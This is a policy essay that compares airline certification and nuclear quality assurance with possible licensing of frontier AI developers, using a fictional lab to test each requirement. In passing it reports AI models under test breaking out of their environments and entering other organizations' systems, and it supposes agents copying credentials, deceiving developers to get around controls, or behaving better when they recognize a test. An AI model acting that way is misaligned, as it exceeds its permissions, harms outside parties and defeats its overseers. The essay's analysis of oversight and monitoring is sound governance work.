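# Air carrier certificates and nuclear quality assurance programs as models for licensing AI labs

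## Certifying a whole organization, and what AI developers owe today

Organization-level certification is government permission that depends on how a company runs itself. Governments also license people to do skilled work, such as flying an airliner, and approve certain products before anyone may use them. Civil aviation and nuclear power in the United States rely on all three kinds of permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airlines, aircraft and pilots. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of nuclear material, licenses the companies that run power reactors and the people who operate the controls.

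Some lawmakers, researchers and advocacy groups want to require similar permission for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States has no such requirement today, but developers have a mix of binding and voluntary duties, several of which already apply to the company as a whole.

### A pilot, an airplane and an airline

On a scheduled Boeing 737 flight from Denver to Chicago, the captain holds an airline transport pilot certificate with a 737 rating, which the FAA grants to an individual after tests of knowledge and skill. The airplane's design has a type certificate, which the FAA issued to Boeing, and the individual aircraft has an airworthiness certificate. The airline holds an air carrier certificate, which represents the FAA's finding that the company is properly equipped and able to operate safely as an airline. The certificate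 comes with operations specifications, which list what the airline may do and under what limits.

Each permission covers failures that the others miss. Suppose a mechanic goes home halfway through a repair and the next shift never learns that the job is unfinished. The pilot is competent and the design is sound, but the company failed to hand over the work properly, and only a rule about the company would address that failure. The FAA can also revoke an airline's certificate while all its pilots keep their licenses.

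The same split appears at Unit 3 of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023. Each control room operator holds a personal NRC license. The NRC separately certified the reactor's design, the Westinghouse AP1000. Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, holds a license to operate the unit. To get it, the company had to satisfy the NRC that it was technically qualified and had a quality assurance program, a set of planned actions for showing that safety-related work meets specifications.

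An air carrier certificate covers a company's whole fleet, while a nuclear license authorizes a company to operate a particular plant. Frontier AI developers look more like airlines, since they release new models every few months and licensing each one from scratch would soon fall behind. But an AI company's worst hazards may come from one or two models at a time, which is closer to the nuclear case.

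### What a rule about the company could reach

A frontier developer's work starts with training, the computation that sets a model's weights (the numbers that turn its input into output). Training takes a great deal of hardware, so it is the developer's easiest activity to see from outside, and lawmakers have mostly used computing power to decide whom to regulate. A rule about how the company operates could specify who may authorize a training run, which test results would halt it, and who can copy the weights.

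During and after training, staff and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computers. These tests carry their own risks, and Mascellino (2026) describes several examples in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their environments. A rule that applied only to the decision to release a model would not have covered how those tests were set up.

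Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a model can do consequential work before any customer sees it. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that internally deployed models can cross dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. It adds that the best evidence of how far AI now automates AI research comes from these deployments, which developers have reasons to keep private. ARI is campaigning for federal regulation, but accepting its first point requires little trust in ARI, because every released model spent some time inside the company first.

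Release is the step most like putting a product on sale, so a product-style approval would naturally go there. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them.

Developers also change models after release by training them further, adjusting filters and connecting them to new tools. Someone has to decide when these changes have produced a different model. A major change to an airplane's design needs FAA approval. Under California's law, the developer's own policy describes how the company decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a new public report.

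### Safety frameworks and the three state laws

That policy is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A framework sets thresholds that trigger specific actions. A company might commit, for example, not to release a model without specified safeguards if the model gives a novice serious help toward making a biological weapon. The framework's effectiveness depends on who picks the threshold, who runs the test and who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Under a purely voluntary framework, the company does all of that and can rewrite the document whenever it likes.

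California, New York and, most recently, Illinois have made frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three statutes follow one template so closely that together they form a de facto national standard.

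The template has two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. The laws target "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

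At the center is a duty on each large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on ten topics. The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, includes among them:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and mitigations tied to them
- review of the test results before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- use of third parties to assess the risks
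- security for unreleased weights
- internal governance that makes sure any of this happens
- the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight

California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference may matter once a regulator starts reading the documents.

The company therefore writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. In California the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the attorney general is responsible for suing. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's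 revenue. ARI criticizes the laws for setting no minimum for what a framework must promise, which lets a company lower its legal exposure by promising less. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval.

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses that other schedule in California, but the agency must agree to it in New York and Illinois. The summaries are not made public, and developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they give outsiders access to it.

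Incident reporting requirements are narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in the other two states, with a 24-hour limit where someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the definition requires actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The testing incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify unless the models had also deceived their developers, whereas an airline's regulator would want reports of near misses too.

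New York and Illinois go one step further, with the closest thing to a license in American AI law. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the administrative costs. They must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. It lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three points of contact, but nothing that shows whether the company is competent. Neither statute lets the agency reject a complete and truthful filing because the company is unsafe, so the requirement is a form of registration. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

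Illinois alone also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028.

These obligations could change. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. President Trump signed an executive order in late 2025 aimed at limiting such regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can challenge the statute in court.

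### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, but is still bound by the Act.

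The code's safety chapter is closer to an organizational rule than anything in the state laws. Signatories adopt a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each covered model. They also assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. Some people manage the risk, others monitor how it is managed, an assurance function checks both, and a board-level body oversees all of them. Signatories also commit to giving these people enough staff, money and computing power, and to protecting employees who raise concerns. The Act gave the Commission enforcement powers over these companies from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

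In the United States the nearest equivalent is a promise. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not among them. By Mascellino's account, the signatories committed to four layers of control:

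1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses the controls.
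4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure fixes happen.

This is about how a company runs itself, and on paper it resembles the European division of labor. The words "auditor or evaluator" leave some room for interpretation, since evaluators usually test models and auditors usually test organizations.

The accord had no dates at first, but in December the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.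 The sequence is a little odd, because the deadline for hiring the auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards it would presumably audit against. Those standards are the company's own, and the auditor has no deadline to finish.

The accord also has no penalty for violations. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

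| Regime | Binding? | From | Outside check | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois act | Yes | January 2027 (filing); January 2028 (framework and audit) | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
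| EU AI Act, with the code | The Act is; signing the code is optional | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | External model evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | No | September 2026 | External auditor or evaluator | None |

None of these is a license. No US agency examines a frontier developer before it trains or releases a model, and none issues a certificate it could later withdraw. ARI and others have proposed changing this, but none of the proposals is in force. ARI also asserts that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but gives no example. If the claim is right, the government is informally vetoing individual products, and developers, unlike airlines applying for a certificate, have no published list of what they must show to avoid a veto.

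### Four questions and three verdicts

Moving from duties to permission is a large step, because a company under a duty can carry on until someone proves a breach, while one that needs a certificate can't start until it has shown that it can do the job. Whether the airline and nuclear rules would help with that step depends on the requirement, and four questions sort the requirements fairly well.

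1. What must the company do?
2. What does the requirement rely on in aviation or nuclear power? Many rules look self-contained and in fact lean on settled engineering standards, a trained inspectorate or decades of accident records.
3. Does a frontier developer have a counterpart, both to the thing the rule governs and to the thing it leans on?
4. What could an inspector check that would tell real compliance from paper compliance?

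FAA rules require that airline pilots get at least ten hours off before a flight duty period. The rule is based on research into fatigue and on a clear idea of whose alertness matters. AI companies also have people who monitor models as they work, some of them at night, but nobody has established which of those jobs resemble flying, or how tired a person can be before oversight fails. Compliance with a rest rule would be easier to check, because an inspector could compare the duty roster with login records rather than accept a signed statement that everyone had rested, which would be only paper compliance.

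A requirement carries over if a frontier developer already has a counterpart and an inspector could check it from records the company keeps or could easily start keeping. It carries over conditionally if it makes sense for an AI company but depends on something that must be built first, such as an agreed test standard or a body of qualified inspectors. This verdict is useful only if it names what is missing. Pilot rest rules fall into this second group, and what is missing is knowledge about which jobs matter. A requirement does not carry over if it depends on something that AI development lacks and nobody has a credible way to supply.

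Some requirements will fail, but the comparison is still worth making. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Many concern arms races and treaties, and only one group concerns domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they can make the comparison more informative, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That lesson is most useful when it comes with a reason, which the second and third questions are meant to supply.

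## How an airline earns its certificate

Under section 44705 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA must issue an airline a certificate when it finds, after investigation, that the airline is "properly and adequately" equipped and able to operate safely. Section 44702 also requires the agency to consider an airline's duty to provide service "with the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest", a phrase repeated in the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*. Neither section contains much that an inspector can measure, so the FAA divides the finding into many smaller ones across five phases.

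Under the statute, the FAA "shall issue" a certificate to an applicant that meets the standard, so it can't refuse on the ground that the country has enough airlines. *Certification*, the government's online text of the airline certification rules (eCFR, Part 119), lists the reasons it can refuse. The FAA may turn away a company that lost an earlier certificate. It may also turn away one that gives a key job to somebody who held a similar job at an airline that lost its certificate, if that person materially contributed to the loss. Without that rule, the managers of a bad airline could close it and reopen under a new name.

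### The second permission

An airline needs economic authority, a separate permission from the Secretary's office at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. The department's *U.S. Air Carriers* sets out the three-part test that staff apply. They look at whether the managers have the experience to run this kind of airline, whether the company has its starting capital or a verifiable plan to raise it, and whether its owners and managers have a history of safety violations or consumer fraud. US citizens must also own and control the company, with at least 75 percent of the voting interest.

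In 1996, an applicant needed enough money to cover its start-up costs plus a reserve of three months' normal operating expenses, according to *Certification of New Airlines*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. A third party has to confirm that the money exists before the airline's authority takes effect. Part 119 separately requires financial disclosures, including a recent balance sheet, overdue debts, pending lawsuits and a six-month cash forecast, but only from commercial operators that fly within a single state.

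The department first publishes a tentative finding, and rival airlines and members of the public can object before it becomes final. The department can limit the authority it grants, for example to one year or to a maximum number of aircraft. It reviews a company again after a change of owners, a major change in management or a bankruptcy filing.

### Five phases and three gates

A gate is a list of things an applicant must finish before the FAA will go further. The first gate comes at the end of the formal application, the second at the end of the design assessment, and the third in the middle of the performance assessment, just before the applicant flies.

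An airline begins pre-application by submitting a statement of intent. According to the FAA's *Completing the Pre-Application Checklist*, the agency then checks whether it has inspectors available for the project. Meanwhile, the company designs its procedures, writes its manuals and applies for economic authority.

In its formal application, the company submits those manuals along with its aircraft leases or proof of ownership, its outsourcing contracts, the names of its required managers and a training plan for its first check pilots. It also names an accountable executive, the one person with final responsibility for the airline's safety performance. The application also includes a letter of compliance covering four parts of the aviation rules, including Part 121, which governs the operation of large airliners.

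During design assessment, inspectors mostly read documents. They answer a set of questions about each part of the airline's operation, compare the company's documents with the rule behind each question, and consult FAA guidance on the rule's purpose. Part 121, for instance, requires procedures for finishing maintenance that a shift change has interrupted. An inspector would find that procedure in the manual and judge whether a mechanic who followed it would hand the job over properly. A procedure has to satisfy the letter and intent of the rule and let staff work safely.

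This phase also covers the design of the applicant's safety management system (SMS), its organization-wide process for finding hazards and controlling risk. Every answer on the questionnaire must be "yes".

The FAA looks for policies and procedures that let an airline manage hazards and risks. The agency's *Completing the Certification Process* explains that the FAA "is not looking for the absence of hazards and risks" because that would be impractical in aviation.

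In the performance assessment, inspectors watch the airline do what its manuals describe. The accountable executive first has the airline audit itself, fix what it finds and send the FAA the results. Inspectors check that each aircraft matches its approved design. They then run tabletop exercises, putting scenarios to the airline's staff and discussing the results. The airline must correct any weakness before it flies. Where the rules call for it, the airline also demonstrates an emergency evacuation and a ditching (an emergency landing on water).

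Proving flights come last. The FAA issues a letter that authorizes them, and the applicant flies under Part 121 as if it already had its certificate. The hours are in the eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests*, the text of section 121.163:

- An airplane type that nobody has yet proven in that kind of operation needs at least 100 hours. The FAA can reduce the total, but not the ten hours that must take place at night.
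- For each type of airplane, an airline needs at least 50 hours for each kind of operation it plans, unless the FAA authorizes otherwise.
- A type whose design has materially changed, for example through a different sort of engine, needs 50 hours again.

A new airline with a well-established airplane such as the 737 would normally have to complete 50 hours of proving flights, including a representative number into airports along its routes. On these flights it may carry cargo if the FAA approves, but no ordinary passengers.

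After that the FAA issues the certificate and the operations specifications, provided the applicant can show its economic authority.

The FAA tells applicants that in the performance phase it used to concentrate on what was going wrong, and now concentrates on what is working well, on the assumption that a well-designed process should perform as intended. That assumption seems fair for procedures that many airlines have used for decades, but it would be a poor starting point for a procedure that no company has ever tried.

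### How long it takes, and who gives up

An applicant must file at least 90 days before it wants to start flying, but the process can take far longer. According to Air Data News' *US charter operator Best Jets to expand with four Embraer E170s*, the Minnesota charter company filed its statement of intent in April 2025 and announced its Part 121 certification on August 27, 2026. This took about sixteen months, even though Best Jets already held a certificate to fly smaller charters. One case is thin evidence for a typical duration, but it shows that experience doesn't always make the process quick.

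According to the GAO, 180 companies applied between January 1990 and July 1995, and 90 of them began flying. Another 33 had received a tentative finding of fitness but had not started service, 47 had withdrawn or had their applications dismissed or denied, and ten were still waiting. Lack of money was the main reason for failure. Each successful certification took FAA inspectors an average of 1,835 hours, a little under a working year for one person, and cost the government over $150,000, while applicants paid an average of $760.

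The FAA spent about 1,800 hours on one applicant before giving up. The company planned to fly only DC-9 jets, but its maintenance manuals included instructions for replacing propellers. The agency added the gates to its certification process in October 1995 to prevent this kind of waste, so they began as a way to ration inspectors' time, whatever their effect on safety.

In October 2013, 1,029 applicants were waiting for FAA certification, 138 of them for more than three years, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weak Processes Have Led to a Backlog of Flight Standards Certification Applications* (2014). That count includes flight schools and repair stations as well as air operators, so it is weak evidence about large airlines in particular. The FAA still described a significant backlog in *Changes to Application for Certification Process* (2025) and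 announced that it would stop accepting incomplete applications. Under its *Disposition of Incomplete or Insufficient Air Operator and Air Agency Certification Applications* (2026), the agency may consider an application withdrawn if the applicant doesn't answer a list of deficiencies within 15 days.

### What the certificate allows

The certificate itself contains only the airline's name, its main base, a number, a date and the responsible FAA office. The detailed terms are in the operations specifications. For a scheduled airline, these list every aircraft by type, registration and serial number, every regular airport, the kinds of operation it may conduct, its routes and areas, the time limits for overhauling engines and other parts, and whether it may carry hazardous materials. The airline may not use an aircraft or a scheduled airport that is not listed there.

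An airline adds permissions gradually by applying to amend its specifications, usually at least 15 days ahead. The notice rises to 90 days for a merger, a new kind of operation, or an aircraft type with no record in airline service, and some of these changes require new proving flights. Breeze Airways, which already flew within the United States, announced in September 2025 that it had won approval as a "flag" carrier, the category that covers international routes. Breeze said no airline had gone through that evaluation for more than ten years, according to Centre for Aviation's *Breeze Airways receives Flag Carrier designation, to launch international services from Jan-2026* (2025).

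The FAA can also narrow the permission on its own initiative. Normally it gives written notice, allows at least seven days for a reply and waits at least 30 days before the change takes effect. A petition for reconsideration puts the change on hold. In an emergency, the change takes effect the day the airline receives notice, but the FAA must state its reasons. Permission can also lapse through disuse, so a scheduled airline that stops a kind of operation for more than 30 days must tell the FAA five days before resuming and make itself available for a full re-inspection.

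### An AI developer applies

Suppose Congress has created an agency for AI with the FAA's certification powers, and a fictional developer called Wexcombe applies to it. Wexcombe wants to train its first model above 10²⁶ operations, use it internally as a coding agent, and then sell access to it.

The pre-application step would be easy to copy. Wexcombe would describe its planned training runs, data centers and intended uses, and the agency would check whether it had the staff to handle the application. A financial test would also make sense. A developer short of cash may skimp on safety testing, just as an airline may skimp on maintenance. A bankrupt developer also leaves behind model weights that its creditors could sell, and a review triggered by bankruptcy or a change of owners would catch such a sale.

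The first problem is the letter of compliance, in which an airline explains how it will meet rules that somebody else wrote. Under the state laws, Wexcombe would mostly explain how it complies with its own safety framework. An inspector could confirm that Wexcombe had a procedure for keeping each promise, but could not tell Wexcombe that a promise was too weak.

Design assessment would therefore work for some subjects but be much harder for others. An inspector reviewing access to the weights can ask who may copy them, who approves a request, whether one person can do both and where the system records it, and each question has a definite answer. An inspector could also check that Wexcombe has a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, but would have no accepted figure to compare it with. The FAA checks that an airline manages its hazards, rather than that it has none,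 and this approach suits AI well because no developer can show that a model is harmless. But a company can only manage hazards that it can recognize, and the aviation industry has had far longer to learn what its hazards are.

Tabletop exercises need very little adaptation. The inspector might tell Wexcombe's staff that it is 2 a.m. on a Sunday and a monitoring system has flagged an internal agent for copying login credentials, then ask who gets the alert, whether that person can cut off the agent's access without waking an executive, and how anyone would find out what else the agent touched. Wexcombe could then actually shut down every running copy of the model while the inspector timed it, much as an airline's crew has to demonstrate an evacuation.

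An airline does nothing dangerous to the public until the end of the process, but Wexcombe can't demonstrate how it handles a powerful model until it has trained one, and by then the risk has already begun. The licensing agency could adapt the FAA's letter authorizing proving flights to permit one training run at a stated scale, followed by restricted internal use, with every rule already in force. The most important approval would then come before the training run, and the final certificate would come after the agency had watched Wexcombe handle the resulting model.

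Companies that already operate frontier models pose another difficulty, because they can't go back to phase one. An agency would have to let them continue under provisional permission while it reviewed their applications, which could take years if the agency were slow. New entrants would have to wait in the meantime, which would protect the incumbents.

Phased gates could work for licensing AI labs if there were rules detailed enough for an inspector to check a manual against and enough inspectors able to do the checking, but both are missing. Without enough inspectors, applicants would be left waiting at the gates.

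### Sample operations specifications

Wexcombe's permissions might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Activity | Wexcombe may | It needs an amendment to | An inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Run training jobs of up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, fine-tuning included, at two listed data centers | Start a larger run or use another site | Job scheduler logs, against electricity records |
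| Internal agents | Let its model W-1 write and run code in listed research projects | Give W-1 access to stored weights, the open internet or the power to approve its own changes | Permission settings and access logs |
| Hazard testing | Test cyber and biological abilities on one isolated cluster | Connect that cluster to any outside network | Network settings, and an attempt to connect out |
| Release | Sell access to W-1 on its own servers | Publish the weights or release another model | The list of models in service |
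| Modification | Fine-tune W-1 with up to 1 percent of its original computing power | Exceed that, or add tools that act on outside systems | The record of changes to the model |

The third row would have covered the testing incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. Under a specification like this one, a test cluster with a path to the internet would be a violation even if no model ever used that path.

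If Wexcombe later wanted its agents to launch training runs themselves, it would apply for an amendment covering only that change and show how it would supervise them. A routine addition might need 15 days' notice and a new kind of activity 90 days', although 90 days is a long time at the pace of AI releases. In an emergency, the agency could withdraw a single permission without stopping the rest of the business. It would have to give reasons, which would be an improvement on the unexplained blocking of releases that ARI alleges.

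The weakest entry is the limit on computing power. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models than the agency intended. Limits on access are more durable, because a rule that keeps AI agents away from the weights means the same thing however capable the agents become.

Another disadvantage is that most of the evidence in the table would come from Wexcombe's own logs, whereas outsiders can see airports and registration numbers. An inspector can still test some entries directly and compare others with records from electricity suppliers or cloud companies.

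Limited permissions are the part of the airline process that carries over best to AI labs. Developers already control who and what can access their systems, keep records of large training runs and know which models they have in service. An agency could write useful limits on access, training runs and deployed models before anyone settles how to measure a dangerous capability.

### What could serve as a proving flight

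The nearest equivalent to a proving flight is a period of restricted internal use. Wexcombe's agents would do real work for Wexcombe under the full rules, with no customers and no access to outside systems, while inspectors watched. Just as an airline's proving flights must include ten hours at night, this period would have to include times when few people were on duty.

The FAA uses proving flights to learn whether dispatchers, mechanics and crews can do ordinary work together. The flights are too few to measure the risk of rare failures. A 50-hour program amounts to about twenty flights the length of Denver to Chicago, and twenty flights without an accident would give 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate was below about one flight in seven. Even a rate well below that would be unacceptable for an airline. For rare failures, the FAA relies mainly on the separate approval of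 the airplane's design and the long service record of the type.

A new AI model has neither of those. Testing at a larger scale helps in principle, because a developer can run many copies at once. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 percent confidence that something happens less than once in *N* tasks takes about 3*N* tasks in which it never happens. To show that an agent does something dangerous less than once in a million tasks, Wexcombe would need about three million tasks without a dangerous act, which is practical for software. Even that might not be enough, because agents doing ten million tasks a week at a rate of one in a million would still commit about ten dangerous acts every week.

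The arithmetic also depends on the test tasks resembling the later ones, and with AI that assumption can fail badly. The behavior may appear only when a model has access to something the restricted environment lacks, such as money or another company's network. A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave better. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix either problem.

A proving run can produce firmer evidence about Wexcombe than about its model. Inspectors could plant simulated incidents in the agents' activity, without telling the people on duty, and record how many the company caught and how fast it responded. If the monitors caught only 95 percent of such incidents, the chance of their catching 59 out of 59 would be just under 5 percent, so a perfect score on 59 would be fairly strong evidence that they do better than that. The result would cover only the kinds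 of incident the inspectors had thought of, but the run would test the people and systems that would have to notice real incidents.

Proving runs could test how well AI developers monitor their models and respond to incidents, but someone would first have to build a varied stock of planted incidents and keep it secret from the developers. The agency would also need to define when a changed model must repeat the run. Section 121.163 has such a definition for airplanes, based on engines and flight characteristics, whereas California leaves each AI developer to describe its own.

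A trial like an airline's proving run is not good evidence that an AI model will not do something rare and dangerous, because nobody has a credible way to make a restricted trial represent every later situation. Wexcombe's permissions would have to be safe even if W-1 misbehaved after a perfect trial, which is why W-1 should be kept away from the stored weights.

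## The safety management system an airline must run

A trial before certification can't cover every situation that comes later, so the FAA also requires an airline to keep looking for danger once it is flying. The requirement is in Part 5 of the aviation rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems*. The SMS that Part 5 prescribes has at least four components:

- Safety policy is a written commitment that the accountable executive signs. It sets safety objectives, the duties of managers and staff, the rules for reporting hazards, the behavior that leads to discipline, an emergency plan and a code of ethics.
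- Safety risk management is the process for analyzing a change or a newly found problem and deciding what to do about it.
- Safety assurance is the monitoring that shows whether those decisions worked.
- Safety promotion is training and communication, so that staff know the hazards relevant to their jobs and why procedures change.

An SMS has to find dangers that nobody has written a specification for, whereas a nuclear quality assurance program checks work against an existing one. Part 5 therefore leaves most of the content to the airline and does not list hazards to find or controls to adopt. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), which explains the original rule, reports that several industry groups asked for a definition of an acceptable level of safety. The agency declined and told each airline to use the existing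 aviation regulations as its baseline. Those regulations already cover fuel reserves, crew training, maintenance and much else, so an airline's own analysis starts from an already demanding standard.

### From a change to a control

Suppose a fictional airline, Larkfield Air, wants to fly its 737s to a mountain town in winter, where the runway is short and often snowy.

Section 5.51 requires an airline to apply risk management when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one, develops a new operating procedure, or discovers a hazard or a failing control. The FAA uses "system" broadly, to include aircraft, crews, training, dispatch and fueling but not advertising or payroll. Its examples of changes that trigger the process include a new route, a new fleet, a new contractor and new flight-planning software, so Larkfield's route qualifies.

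Section 5.53 then requires the airline to analyze the system, considering its purpose, environment, and procedures, the people and equipment it needs, and its interfaces with other systems. Larkfield would note that it is carrying skiers on a tight weekend schedule, the terrain is steep, its crews have never landed there, and it depends on the airport's snowplows.

The airline uses that analysis to identify hazards, which are conditions or objects that could "foreseeably" cause or contribute to an incident or accident. In 2023 the FAA proposed replacing "foreseeably" with a looser phrase about potential, but later decided to keep it. Larkfield's main hazard is that a crew continues an approach that is too fast or too high, touches down late on snow and runs off the end of the runway.

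Under section 5.55 the airline must analyze the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and develop any controls it needs. Risk here combines predicted severity and likelihood. Part 5 doesn't require a risk matrix, but it is a common way to do this step. Larkfield's might look like this:

| Likelihood per landing | Minor damage | Serious injuries | Many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1 million | Reduce if practical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
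| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 million | Accept | Accept with a senior manager's approval | Unacceptable |
| Less than 1 in 100 million | Accept | Accept | Accept with a senior manager's approval |

Larkfield's flight recorders show that at similar airports its crews landed from a badly unstable approach once in 250 landings. Larkfield expects snow on the runway for a quarter of its landings, and its engineers estimate that one unstable landing in 50 on snow would end in an overrun. Multiplying the three figures gives one overrun in 50,000 landings. This assumes that unstable approaches are no more common in snow, so it probably understates the risk. An overrun there could cause serious injuries, so the risk is unacceptable.

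The airline proposes two controls. The first requires crews to abandon any approach that is still unstable at 1,000 feet, which Larkfield expects to cut unstable landings to one in 1,000. The second forbids landing when pilots or the airport report poor braking. That should leave one landing in 20 taking place in snow and reduce the chance of an overrun on an unstable landing in snow to one in 200. With both controls, the estimate is one overrun in 4 million landings, which a senior manager can accept. Part 5 requires the airline to make this second estimate before it puts the controls in place, and to specify which levels of management may accept a risk.

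Section 5.57 requires an airline that finds a hazard in its operating environment to notify any "interfacing person" (someone who contributes to the safety of the airline's services) who could address it. If the snowplows usually finish after Larkfield's first arrival, Larkfield has to tell the airport.

### Finding out whether the controls work

Section 5.71 requires the airline to monitor and audit its operations, watch for changes in its environment, evaluate the SMS itself, and investigate incidents, possible violations and hazard notices from outsiders. Airlines have abundant data for this. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), they scan flight recorder data for readings outside set limits and put observers in cockpits on normal flights.

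Each airline must also have a confidential system for employees to report hazards and mistakes "without concern of reprisal". Flight attendants' and pilots' unions worried that managers would use reports against the people who filed them, and asked for a system that ruled out punishment. The FAA kept the reports confidential but left airlines free to discipline willful violations. NASA runs a separate national reporting system, which received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and publishes them without names.

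Larkfield makes 480 landings in its first season, and its recorders show that three were unstable. If its controls worked as predicted, the expected number would be about 0.5, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 percent. A first officer's confidential report explains that captains are reluctant to abandon an approach because the nearest alternative airport is 200 miles away and the flights carry little spare fuel. At the observed rate, the estimated risk is one overrun in 640,000 landings, which is again unacceptable. Section 5.73 requires Larkfield to take the problem back through risk management, and section 5.75 requires a process for correcting it. Larkfield might add fuel, which would address the cause better than another memo to captains.

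An inspector could follow all of this through the records. Airlines must keep monitoring results for at least five years, and risk management results for as long as the control remains relevant.

### From the Colgan crash to the 2024 rule

On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, concluded that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. It also faulted the airline's procedures for managing airspeed in icing conditions. In 2010 Congress passed an airline safety law that, among other things, ordered the FAA to require an SMS at every airline operating under Part 121.

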